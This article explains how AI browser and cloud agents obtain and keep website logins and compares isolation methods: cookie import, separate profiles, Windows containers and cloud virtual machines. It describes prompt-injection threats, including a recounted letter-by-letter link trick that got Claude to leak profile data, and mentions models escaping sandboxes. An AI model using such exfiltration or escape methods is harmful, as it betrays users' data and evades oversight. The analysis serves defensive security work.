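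Two of those categories, single sign-on accounts and webmail, give access to other sites. A single sign-on account lets someone log in to many websites, for example through a "Sign in with Google" button. Suppose the manager imports her Google login but deselects an online shop where she uses that button. The agent can still log in to the shop by pressing it. Her webmail is just as risky, because the agent can use it to reset most of her other passwords. Deselecting sites further down the list therefore gives little protection if these two accounts stay selected.

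The new default also works against Anthropic's own advice. On the same help page, the company strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data, yet a user who confirms the import without reading the list gives the browser the bank's cookies. The blocklist may keep Claude off some of those sites. But someone who wants to import only the wholesaler's login from a list of 40 sites has to deselect the other 39, and many people will import them all instead.

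Logins also build up over time. Any account the user signs in to in the built-in browser stays available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on that computer. After six months of small jobs, the agent's profile may hold much the same logins as the user's everyday profile. Administrators can turn off cookie import, which is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers, but Anthropic notes that cookies already imported remain until they expire or the user clears them.

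### A copied login has the same powers

A copied cookie contains the same code as the original, so the website finds the same account and allows the same actions. When the agent opens the wholesaler's portal in its own browser with a copy of the manager's cookie, it can read prices, but it can also order boxes, change the delivery address and download past invoices, because the manager can.

When someone signs in afresh in the agent's browser, the website issues a new code and treats that browser as a separate session. Globus, a service that researchers use to share data, gives the example of a user who signs in to an application in Firefox and again in Chrome, which creates two sessions. The manager can often end the agent's session without ending her own, but the agent still has her full account while its session lasts.

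The agent's powers shrink only if it signs in to a different account. Some business websites let a customer add users with limited rights. If the wholesaler's portal does, the manager can create an account that lets the agent see prices but not place orders.

| Login | How the agent gets it | What it allows at the website | How the person withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The agent works in the browser where the person is signed in | Whatever the person can do | Remove the agent from that browser |
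| Copied | The person imports cookies into the agent's browser | Whatever the person can do, unless the site asks for the password again | Clear the agent's cookies. Signing out at the website may sign the person out too |
| New sign-in to the same account | The person signs in again in the agent's browser | Whatever the person can do, with the same exception | End the agent's session |
| Separate account | The person creates an account for the agent | What that account's rights allow | Reduce those rights or close the account |

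The exception can be useful because some sites ask for the password again before a payment or a change of address. An imported cookie doesn't contain the password, but the password manager in the everyday browser might fill it in.

A separate browser can therefore leave out accounts that the agent doesn't need and keep the agent away from the person's tabs. It doesn't limit what the agent can do with an account once the login is in that browser. Whether the login is inherited or copied also affects what a website's records can show about who acted, though with a copied login they may show very little.

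### Ego-Lite and the four meanings of "separate"

Ego-Lite is a browser in which AI agents can operate websites for the user. It is built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome. Any agent that can run code, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can control it. Its entry in BetaList, a directory of new companies, is titled *ego lite* and advertises "Spaces" in which agents "work in separate workspaces without touching your tabs". According to the entry, the browser imports the user's Chrome data in one click, and its agents use the user's real, logged-in sessions.

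Both descriptions can be true because, by this account, a Space separates the agent's tabs from the person's while both use the same logins. The manager could write an email in one Space while an agent in another deleted messages from the same mailbox. She would keep her place on the page, which is convenient, but her mailbox would have no extra protection. The entry's claim that data stays local needs the same caution as BrowserOS's.

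Another browser, Wavebox, uses the same word for a stronger boundary. Wavebox's *Why has a new Space been created for me?* explains that each Space keeps its own cookies, so a user can have a work Gmail account open in one and a home account in another. A user can test any product that promises separate workspaces by signing in to a website in one workspace and opening the same site in another. If the user is already signed in there, the two workspaces share login state.

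Giving the agent a separate tab only stops it from disturbing the page the person has open. A separate window adds no further protection. Chromium's *User Sessions* notes that one profile can span several browser windows, so two windows may well share cookies.

Separate browser profiles keep login state apart, as Cowork's built-in browser does if the user imports nothing. However, this separation holds only if the agent stays inside the browser. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that programs, including any command-line tools an agent calls, normally inherit the permissions of the Windows account that starts them. An agent that can run commands under the manager's Windows account may therefore be able to open the folder that holds her everyday browser profile. Cowork reduces this danger by running Claude's code in a virtual machine and checking which folders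 the user has opened to it, but a simpler host application might do neither.

Separate website accounts limit what the agent can do on those websites, such as placing orders or making payments, but they don't restrict its access to files on the user's computer. An agent with a view-only account at the wholesaler could still read the bakery's payroll if it runs in a Windows account that can open the file.

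A separate Windows user can keep the agent out of the manager's files and its programs off her desktop, but Windows can't control what the wholesaler's server does with a valid cookie. If she copies her login into the agent's Windows account, the agent can still order boxes. To limit both file access and orders, she needs a separate Windows user and a separate account at the website.

A virtual machine strengthens the same boundary by giving the agent its own copy of the operating system. To reach the manager's files, a program would have to break out of the virtual machine as well as get past the file permissions. A virtual machine is therefore a better place to run unchecked code, but it changes nothing on the website's side.

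### How far the Windows agent workspace has got

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced separate agent accounts in October as part of an experimental feature that is off by default. In November, *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced that members of Microsoft's testing programme could use the workspace with Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files. Only an administrator can switch the feature on, and it is then on for everyone who uses that computer.

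An agent's account has limited access to the folder where Windows keeps a user's personal data. That folder normally contains the person's browser profile, so the agent shouldn't be able to read the cookies from their everyday browsing. The agent can request access to six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. Since December 2025, Windows has asked for consent first, and for each agent the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

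Those six folders hold most of what people would want to protect. If the bakery's payroll is in Documents, an agent with permission to tidy up Documents can read and change it, even though the agent has a separate account. The permission also appears to cover all six folders together, so the manager couldn't give the agent access to Downloads alone. By default, the agent can use any program that is available to every user of the computer. Her old accounting program will work in the workspace if she installed it for all users and the agent can read the folder where its data is stored. She can keep the agent from using a program by installing it for one user only.

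Microsoft lists known problems that follow from treating an agent as another user. Anyone who tries to shut down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation may get a warning that someone else is still using it and could lose unsaved work. In the same preview versions, Windows doesn't go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation. A user who relied on sleep to limit when the agent runs would lose that limit without changing any setting.

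Microsoft took the idea further in June 2026 with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), presented in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. The lightest kind, a process container, restricts one program within the user's own environment and suits an agent that writes and runs code. A session container gives the agent a different Windows account, with its own desktop and clipboard, so the agent can't read what the user has just copied or put a fake window in front of them. Microsoft said at the time that the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop.

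MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* presents it as the successor to the agent workspace and describes session containers as suitable for agents that operate graphical programs. The strongest option, a very small virtual machine isolated by the processor's hardware, is still experimental. Microsoft says it wants this option because language models are getting better at escaping from software sandboxes.

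If a developer lists too few files or services, the agent gets stuck. MXC therefore has a learning mode, which blocks forbidden operations and records each attempt, and a permissive mode, which records them but lets them through. Permissive mode helps developers find out what an agent needs, but the rules provide no protection while it is on.

According to Clubic, the release restricts an agent on a Windows computer only if its application has adopted MXC, and only during tasks that the application runs in a container. GitHub Copilot, Codex and OpenClaw support MXC, while support in Claude Code is still to come. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), identity controls that would distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's will also come later. An application that supports only process containers gives the agent no desktop or Windows account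 of its own, so it matters to buyers which kind of container an application uses.

### How much separation is worth the trouble

A local-first user could object that a separate workspace takes away what made the agent convenient. Claude in Chrome can start on the page the manager is looking at, with her half-completed order still in the form. An agent in another browser has to find the page again and may not have the login. Anthropic recommends the extension for work on a page in front of the user and the built-in browser for work the user wants to hand over.

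That division seems right for a person who is at the keyboard, but a scheduled run at eight in the morning has no open page to start from. The agent needs one website and perhaps one folder, but none of the manager's other logins. For unattended work, she only has to sign in once in the separate browser, and the agent can't access her bank account as long as she doesn't import everything.

A separate operating-system user takes more effort to set up and is most useful for an agent that runs commands or opens files from strangers. For an agent that only visits websites, a limited account at the wholesaler would help more. Many websites don't offer limited accounts, especially to private customers. If a site doesn't, the manager has to decide whether to trust the agent with her whole account there, because running the agent in a separate browser doesn't limit what it can do in that account.

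## The case for giving the agent its own computer in the cloud

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have put their newest personal agents on servers the companies run. If the bakery's manager used one of these agents, her laptop would have only an app for sending it messages. The eight o'clock price check would run in a data centre, in a browser where she had signed in once, and the report would reach her phone even if her laptop was shut.

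The companies' main argument is reliability. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer projects, has a cloud browser that can keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user no longer has to keep a machine powered, awake, signed in and running the right program. Someone still has to be available, because ChatGPT Work pauses whenever it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. A task that reaches a payment overnight waits until someone responds. Running in the cloud also doesn't guarantee constant monitoring. Duet can miss updates between its checks, Business Today reports.

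A separate computer also protects the user's own. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* presents this as a safety feature of Dots, since any damage the agent does is on a different machine. This is strong protection for local files, because an agent in a data centre can't delete the bakery's payroll from an office computer it has no connection to. But much of what people would hate to lose is online. A cloud agent with access to Summer Yue's mailbox could have done just as much damage as OpenClaw did.

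The provider can also supervise an agent that runs on its servers by logging each run, adding a safety check for every customer at once, and halting an agent that misbehaves. According to TechRadar, OpenAI promises that its safeguards will pause or stop a Dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. OpenClaw's developers can't do this when their program runs on a user's own Mac mini.

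### What each company provides

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent of 2025 already worked on a virtual computer in the cloud, but OpenAI disabled its memory at launch, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. This autumn's products keep the browser, files and memory for the next task.

In *nanoMuse*, Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed description of Muse, which Meta released on 8 September. They compared Meta's public statements with a copy of Muse's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. They are building an open-source rival, and a prompt shows only what Meta tells the model, but they mark the source of each claim. Meta has stated publicly that each user gets a Linux virtual machine, which holds the user's files, memory, credentials and conversation. According to the prompt, Meta replaces this machine about once an hour and carries the home folder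 over to the next one, so the user keeps the same folder but not the same machine. The prompt also describes the memory, which includes one file about the agent, one about the user, and one for each person or group in the user's life.

Dots can carry context from one channel to another, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot with no assigned task does read-only research in the user's connected apps and can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. That seems a sensible limit on work that nobody requested. The agent can still be exposed to prompt injection by reading planted text, but it can't act on that text straight away.

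Google's Gemini Spark works mainly in services where Google already has the user's data. Shivam gives the example of Spark taking information from Gmail, organising it in a Google Sheet and keeping documents or calendars up to date under ongoing instructions. Using Spark changes less about who holds a person's data than using any of the other agents, if their mail and files are already with Google.

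Anthropic's Duet starts with access to whatever the user has already given Claude. A manager who linked her Gmail to Claude last year for one small job would have it connected to Duet on the first day. Users can keep separate channels for different topics, but all the channels share the same memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Duet can therefore use what it remembers from the bakery's payroll channel in the channel for the family holiday.

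| | Machine | Browser | What carries over | What the user connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud | Chromium, with cookies and tabs kept between tasks | Files, the conversation, and memory files the user can open and edit | Apps and website logins, and optionally a phone or Mac |
| Dots | A virtual machine for each Dot | Its own | Context from projects and from different channels | Any of more than 4,000 apps, website logins, and optionally a computer |
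| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud infrastructure | Works through Google services such as Gmail and Docs | Ongoing instructions and context | The Google services it is to work in |
| Claude Duet | A virtual machine in the cloud | Its own, for sites without a connector | Conversation history, plus memory and skills from the Claude account | Nothing new for apps already linked to Claude, otherwise apps and website logins |

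Some of this has changed since launch. On 2 October Meta published software that lets people connect homemade gadgets to Muse, and it has been testing a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse can't complete. Google planned to start converting Gems, its customised versions of Gemini, into Skills in November. Skills are reusable instructions that Gemini applies when they seem relevant, so users no longer have to pick one for each job.

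Duet has changed least because it appeared only on 21 October. Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* reported that it still had a waiting list and was limited to individual subscribers in the United States. On 5 November, however, Anthropic began letting American customers link bank, card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. If Duet can read the data from these accounts, it will have much more information about its users than it did in October.

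### Signing in without showing the model the password

A cloud browser starts without any of the user's logins, which ruled out many useful jobs when *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July. OpenAI offered the browser only for public websites at first, according to the July version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and added signed-in websites in late August. The difficulty was getting a password into a browser operated by a model without giving the model the password.

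Suppose the manager asks ChatGPT Work to check the wholesaler's prices. When the cloud browser reaches the portal's sign-in page, the agent pauses. A second model checks the request and where her information will go for signs of phishing. The manager sees the portal's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before she types anything. She then enters her username and password in a secure form, which sends them straight to the cloud browser to enter on the portal. If the portal requires a two-factor code, she supplies that too.

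The portal accepts the password and sends back a cookie, which the cloud browser saves. The model resumes only after that, on a page that already shows the user's account. According to OpenAI, the model never sees the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. ChatGPT does keep the cookie, so the next morning's run starts signed in.

Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, tried this the day after its release. He couldn't get it to work in Safari on his Mac. Some websites refused the login, and at other times the agent asked him to take over a browser window that had frozen. On his iPhone, he signed in to one site with a simple password form and to another after solving several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. He could then use both sites from his Mac without signing in again, because the login was stored only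 in OpenAI's cloud.

According to Meta's account, as summarised by Liu and colleagues, Muse also pauses the model that operates the browser while other software fills in a form with a credential the model never sees. Meta says the model works from an accessibility tree, a structured description of a page's buttons, fields and text, like those used by screen readers for blind people.

For other requests that need a secret, the agent holds a surrogate token in place of the real credential. A separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow each request. If Sentinel allows it, software at the network boundary replaces the surrogate token with the real credential as the request leaves. A planted message might persuade the agent to reveal its token, but the agent doesn't have the real credential.

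Anthropic has built something similar for Duet. A form in the Claude app encrypts the password and sends it to the cloud browser, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). For connected apps, a separate service adds the sign-in tokens to each request. The agent can tell the browser to open a page, click or type, but it can't read the browser's cookies. Duet also pays with a virtual card, so the purchase doesn't use the user's real card details, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

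Dots use saved passwords, which OpenAI also hides from the model. If the wholesaler's cookie expires on Sunday, ChatGPT Work has to wait for the manager to sign in again, while a Dot could presumably sign in by itself and deliver Monday's report on time. But the password has to be stored where the Dot's software can reach it at any hour. Anthropic plans to let Duet's users approve requests for logins held in the password manager 1Password, which Anthropic's desktop application already supports.

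Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. An outside security firm has examined Duet with access to its source code, but further tests of its cloud browser and sign-in form were still under way in late October. Voorhees could confirm that signing in worked on some sites, but a user cannot verify from the outside what the model received.

### The password is safe, but the account is open

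Hiding the password from the model ensures that no planted notice can make the agent repeat it. This matters because anything the model reads can end up in a transcript, a memory file or a message to a stranger, and many people use the same password on several websites.

The provider's machines still handle the manager's password, however, because the cloud browser needs the actual password, at least briefly, to enter it on the page. She is therefore trusting OpenAI's or Anthropic's software with it, even though she doesn't have to trust the model.

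She also has to recognise the real form, because Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate it. Anthropic tells users that genuine requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in the user has started, so an email from "Duet" asking for a password is a fraud.

Notebookcheck points out that after the sign-in, the cookie left in ChatGPT's cloud browser is enough to open the account without the password or the second factor. Anthropic's design makes the cookie harder to steal, because the agent can't read it and so can't be tricked into sending it to anyone. But the agent can still use the cookie without reading it, for example by clicking a button to download the manager's invoices.

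Planted text still reaches the model, so prompt injection remains possible. A virtual card is similarly limited, since it hides the card number but the customer still pays the bill.

A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows how easily the two issues are confused. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and objecting to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta replied that Muse can't see passwords or payment information, Shivam reports. If that is right, it answers much of the complaint about credentials, but it has no bearing on whether Amazon has to let a customer's agent visit its marketplace.

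Other companies are refusing agents too, reportedly including Yelp and Delta Air Lines. OpenAI acknowledges that a website may block its cloud browser even if the site works in the user's own browser. An agent that uses a browser on the user's computer, with a cookie from the user's sign-in, is probably harder to distinguish from the user. This helps the agent get access but makes it harder to establish later whether the agent or the user visited the site.

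On 28 September, Manus, another agent company, announced Cue, an agent with its own identity as well as its own machine. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having its own email, phone, computer and wallet, within boundaries that the user sets. If Cue orders boxes from its own email address and pays from its own wallet, the most the manager can lose to a planted instruction is the money in that wallet, plus whatever else she has let Cue reach. This extends the separate account from the previous section to email and money. It doesn't help with jobs that involve her existing accounts, such as sorting her mail.

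### What the user gives up

A cloud agent's browser profile is on the provider's servers, and the user manages it through a settings page. OpenAI lets users clear the cloud browser's cookies for one website or all of them, which signs the agent out. But users have no control over the provider's own security, and a company that stores logins for millions of people is a more attractive target for attackers than a single small business. Giving each user a separate virtual machine should make it harder for one break-in to expose everyone, but users can't inspect that separation either.

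Removing what an agent remembers is harder than revoking its access to an app. Suppose the manager connects her accounting service to Duet for a month and then disconnects it. New access stops in both Duet and Claude, but Duet keeps what it has already saved to memory, perhaps including what each employee earns. To remove that information, she has to find and delete it or reset the memory.

The user also loses the chance to see the work on a screen in the same room. The cloud products offer substitutes. Muse shows a live picture of its computer with a stop control, ChatGPT Work can send a link for taking over the browser, and Duet lists tasks in progress. These may well be more informative than watching a pointer move, but the user has to open the app to see them.

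A cloud agent can keep working when the manager's laptop is off, so switching off the laptop doesn't stop it. To stop it, the manager needs the provider's app, an internet connection and a stop button that works. The manager also depends on the provider to wipe the machine. Grok Bot, a similar agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a reset command, but xAI's *Work with Grok Bot* explains that the command rebuilds the computer from the last saved snapshot. This is useful after a crash, but it doesn't remove anything already in the snapshot.

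### Cloud agents linked back to a desktop

A cloud agent can't open the bakery's orders spreadsheet, because the file is on the manager's laptop. The manager can move the file to an online service, which is simplest, or connect the laptop to the agent.

Most of the companies let the agent reach the user's own computer in some way. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* reports that a Dot has no access to the user's computer unless the user explicitly permits it. Grok Bot can run commands on a local Mac or Windows computer if its owner has enabled this and approves. Muse can operate other programs on a Mac through its Mac app, and a paired phone gives it the user's contacts, calendar and location. Cowork's cloud sessions can also reach the user's computer while Claude Desktop is open.

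The link means a computer must again stay awake, but only for part of the job. Suppose the manager closes her laptop on Friday evening and the agent runs at nine on Saturday. It can read the bakery's email but not the spreadsheet, so it has to wait, fail or write a summary with half the orders missing. The incomplete summary is the worst outcome because it can look just like a complete one.

The link to the laptop also weakens the protection that a separate computer was meant to provide. The agent can now reach the laptop, and only the permission settings restrict what it does there. A notice planted on a web page could lead the agent to request a file from the laptop and upload it from the cloud browser. Anthropic warns that computer use has no sandbox, so nothing seals it off from the rest of the computer. If the manager sees something odd and shuts the lid, the agent loses access to the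 laptop but keeps any files it has copied and can go on working with them. The link doesn't seem worth it for one spreadsheet.

### Who should hold the data

Local-first developers object most strongly to the provider having custody of the agent. Liu and colleagues accept much of Muse's design, including its placement of safety checks where the agent can't alter them. But they argue that people should be able to inspect an agent that knows so much about them, and that it should run on hardware they already own or, failing that, on a server they chose. They want its memory to be plain files that a different agent could read, so that people can switch providers without losing what the agent has learned. Muse's users can open and edit its memory files, but the files, the program that uses them and the model all remain with Meta.

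Their second argument is that whoever pays for the agent's computer will make the decisions. A virtual machine for every customer costs money each month, and either a subscription or the provider's other business has to cover it. Duet comes with Anthropic's $20 plan, while individual customers need a plan of at least $100 a month for Dots. A user who stops paying might lose the agent, along with its accumulated memory and logins.

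Liu and colleagues' own program, nanoMuse, runs on the user's phone and computer and keeps its memory in readable files, but they acknowledge that it lacks Muse's isolated virtual machine and surrogate credentials. For now, users who want to keep control of their data have to accept weaker protection against an agent that goes wrong. Unless the model also runs on their own hardware, the provider still receives whatever the agent reads.

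Providers address this partly with controls. Anthropic lets users view, edit and delete what Claude remembers. By default, Claude doesn't save topics such as health, and it never saves some information, including government ID and financial account numbers. These limits are useful, but they cover what Claude saves to memory, not what the agent reads during a task.

They also argue that a provider has to keep some data to catch abuse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model. A single request from a stolen account can look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares requests over time and across accounts. The same applies to an agent that does damage in small steps. This is a good argument for keeping records for a while but a weaker one for having the provider keep them, and Anthropic's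 business customers evidently recognized this.

Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the retention hard to accept. Anthropic then designed an arrangement in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud and Anthropic's employees don't review them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The company running the model then doesn't have to hold the logs, which is a large part of what local-first developers have been asking for. But the arrangement is for enterprises, and Duet isn't available on Enterprise plans. The bakery's manager can't negotiate over where records are kept, as a bank can, and must either let Anthropic keep them or not use Duet.

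## The case against lasting access

The bakery's agent keeps its logins after the price check, wherever it runs. Many security researchers object to this more than to the choice of machine, and want the access to end when the task does.

### Why three useful abilities are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known form of this argument. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private information, reads text that a stranger could have written, and can send information out. Each ability is useful to the manager, who would like an agent that looks up invoices, reads the wholesaler's notices and sends her a report.

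If the agent has all three abilities, one misread page is enough for the theft to succeed, but if it lacks any one of them, the theft fails. An agent that can't open the invoices can't leak them. If it never reads outsiders' text, the attacker has nowhere to plant an instruction. If it can't send anything out, a planted notice may spoil the report, but the attacker won't receive the invoices.

Browsers have long guarded against a similar danger with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. AI Central argues that an agent working across signed-in sites removes this barrier by design. It can read an instruction on one site and carry it out on another.

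Stopping an agent from sending data out is hard because a request for a web page can carry data in the address. Anthropic let its Claude chatbot open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't have it build an address out of private data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul got around this in July 2026. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul made a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to follow the links letter by letter to reach the user's profile. Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer from the pages Claude requested. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

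An attacker can also do damage inside an account without stealing or receiving anything, for example by tricking the agent into ordering 10,000 boxes. This only requires the agent to read a stranger's text and have a login that can place orders.

Developers answer that models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, while an automatic safety check was on, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent of each other, the result would rule out only success rates above about one in 240, at 95 per cent confidence. That is impressive for a coding agent, but it doesn't show that an agent that reads strangers' email every day is safe.

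### What changes when the access never ends

A single supervised task is limited by default. In TechRadar's *Always-on AI Agents put everything hackers could ever want*, a company founder contrasts always-on agents with a chatbot, whose user adds some data, gets an answer and closes the window.

The bakery's price check takes perhaps three minutes a morning, or 15 minutes a week, but the agent stays signed in to the wholesaler for all 10,080 minutes. While the agent is idle, the login does little harm unless someone breaks into the machine. It becomes a problem when the agent starts a different job. At ten, the agent sorts the bakery's email, which anyone can send, while still signed in to the wholesaler. The manager never decided to combine strangers' email with her wholesale account, but the agent has access to both because it stayed signed in after the price check.

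Repeated exposure to attacks also increases the risk. If a planted instruction works once in 1,000 attempts, the risk in one supervised task is negligible. But an agent that meets one attempt every working day, about 260 a year, has a 23 per cent chance of following at least one within a year. Attackers who learn from their failures would probably succeed more often.

An attacker can also exploit the settings an agent keeps between tasks. Microsoft's guidance of 19 February 2026 describes a malicious skill (a downloadable add-on) getting into an agent such as OpenClaw. The attacker may then not need ordinary malware, because a new scheduled task, an altered instruction or a permanently approved tool lets them keep using the agent's valid logins. This activity often looks like legitimate automation.

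### How many OpenClaw installations strangers could reach

Critics most often cite figures about OpenClaw. Its Gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many owners opened the control page to the internet, by mistake or on purpose. According to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), these pages store access keys for several AI services.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 reachable installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for control pages titled with either of the program's two previous names, so it could have missed copies that already used the newest name. Most of the pages required a secret token, so finding a page wasn't enough to get in.

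Other companies found more exposed installations. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported over 30,000 for the security company Bitsight, but that is the total for 27 January to 8 February, not a single day. SecurityScorecard's internet scans found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard called 63 per cent of the installations vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breaches. Its count later passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

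The figures for late March differ by a factor of about eight. longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March, based on how the program responds to a connection. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of over 500,000, including 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. The Censys figure seems more reliable because its date and method are clear, while the *ASTELD* figures are secondhand.

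Outsiders were looking for these machines. A decoy server belonging to the SANS Internet Storm Center logged 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April, a low but steady rate.

The counts show that many people set up OpenClaw badly. They are weaker evidence against lasting access, since people can expose any program by mistake, but lasting access determines how much an intruder finds. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, but these are also weaker evidence against lasting access, because they concern the flaws of one hastily built program. All these figures are older than OpenClaw 2.0. At least 30 per cent of the installations that Censys found seemed to be on Alibaba's rented servers, so moving an agent off the desktop doesn't prevent people from exposing it by mistake.

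### Advice and bans

Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal and work computers. It said organisations that wanted to try OpenClaw should use a separate machine or virtual machine, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data. Sophos reached much the same conclusion in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*. Cisco's researchers warned that attackers could steal keys and credentials from OpenClaw through prompt injection or unsecured connections, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*.

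Microsoft's advice is still on its website. Its Windows containers have supported OpenClaw since October, which makes the agent easier to isolate but doesn't make its logins expire any sooner. Perry (2026) raised the objection as recently as 11 November in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, calling the program very useful but a major security challenge.

By December 2025 the analyst firm Gartner had advised companies to block AI browsers such as Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, including prompt injection, mistaken purchases and employees having the browser complete their security training. Gartner wanted the block to last until companies could manage the risks, and thought cautious companies might need it for longer. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025)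 called a blanket ban futile because the technology was already widespread in workplaces.

In March 2026, China restricted OpenClaw in official workplaces but not across the country. State agencies and the largest state-owned banks received notices restricting its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* adds that some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, while others allowed the program with prior approval. Meanwhile, several local governments were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw.

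Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). The lack of confirmation also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the notices are still in force. Later Chinese measures regulate agents in general. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May policy that requires developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour by agents and says users should keep the final say. A mandatory safety standard was still in draft in September. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

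Singapore's government issued guidance on OpenClaw rather than banning it. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, published on 14 May 2026 by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long periods or giving a single agent access to everything. It also explains how to make an agent's access temporary.

### Access that ends with the task

Critics of lasting access would instead have the host application set up the agent's workstation for each run and remove it afterwards. The application would create an empty browser profile, get a login for the one website the task needs, run the agent, sign out and delete the profile. It would sign out first because deleting the profile removes only the browser's copy of the session cookie, and the website might accept another copy until the session expires.

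Some services use tokens instead. IMDA recommends tokens that cover only the task, expire quickly and stop working after use. The agent holds only a placeholder, as Muse does. Even a stolen token would be useless soon after the run.

A view-only account limits the agent during the run as well, because the website refuses orders whatever the model requests.

Memory needs a different rule because the agent has to keep last week's price for the price check. The agent can propose a note, but the host application saves it only after the owner approves it. Microsoft suggests a looser rule, in which the owner regularly reviews the saved instructions for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. For this task, the host application could accept only a date and a number, so a note could not contain a planted instruction and the manager would have very little to check.

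The operating system can also start fresh. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends read-only containers, where an attacker can't easily leave anything behind. A container takes only one to two minutes to start in the cloud setup that VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes.

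### The price check under these rules

Suppose the wholesaler's portal lets the manager create a user who can see prices but not invoices or the order form. At eight, the host application opens an empty profile and asks her to sign in. She opens the request and enters the password, plus a code if the portal requires one. The agent finds the price of €438 and reports the increase. She approves saving the new price to the agent's memory, and the host application signs out and deletes the profile.

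The planted notice now achieves very little, because the agent has no invoices to forward and no mailbox to send them from. The host application should also restrict the browser to the portal's address, so that the agent can't leak even the prices by opening an attacker's page.

The manager could avoid most of the daily work by keeping the password in a credential store that signs the agent in.

| | Lasting login | Manager signs in each time | Credential store signs in each time |
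|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Sign in once | Create the view-only user | Create the view-only user, store its password and restrict it to this task |
| Each weekday | Nothing | Open the request, enter the password, enter a code if asked, approve the new price | Approve the new price |
| Extra steps in a five-day week | 0 | 15 to 20 | 5 |
| If she is busy at eight | The check runs | The check waits | The check runs, but the new price waits for approval |

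Signing in by hand to check the price of cardboard boxes adds 780 to 1,040 steps over 260 working days. It also means the agent can't work unattended, which was the reason for having it.

The credential store solves this only by keeping a password available day and night. So an agent that starts work by itself needs some lasting access. The manager can control how much that access allows, and here it opens one view-only account for one task.

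### Would people put up with it?

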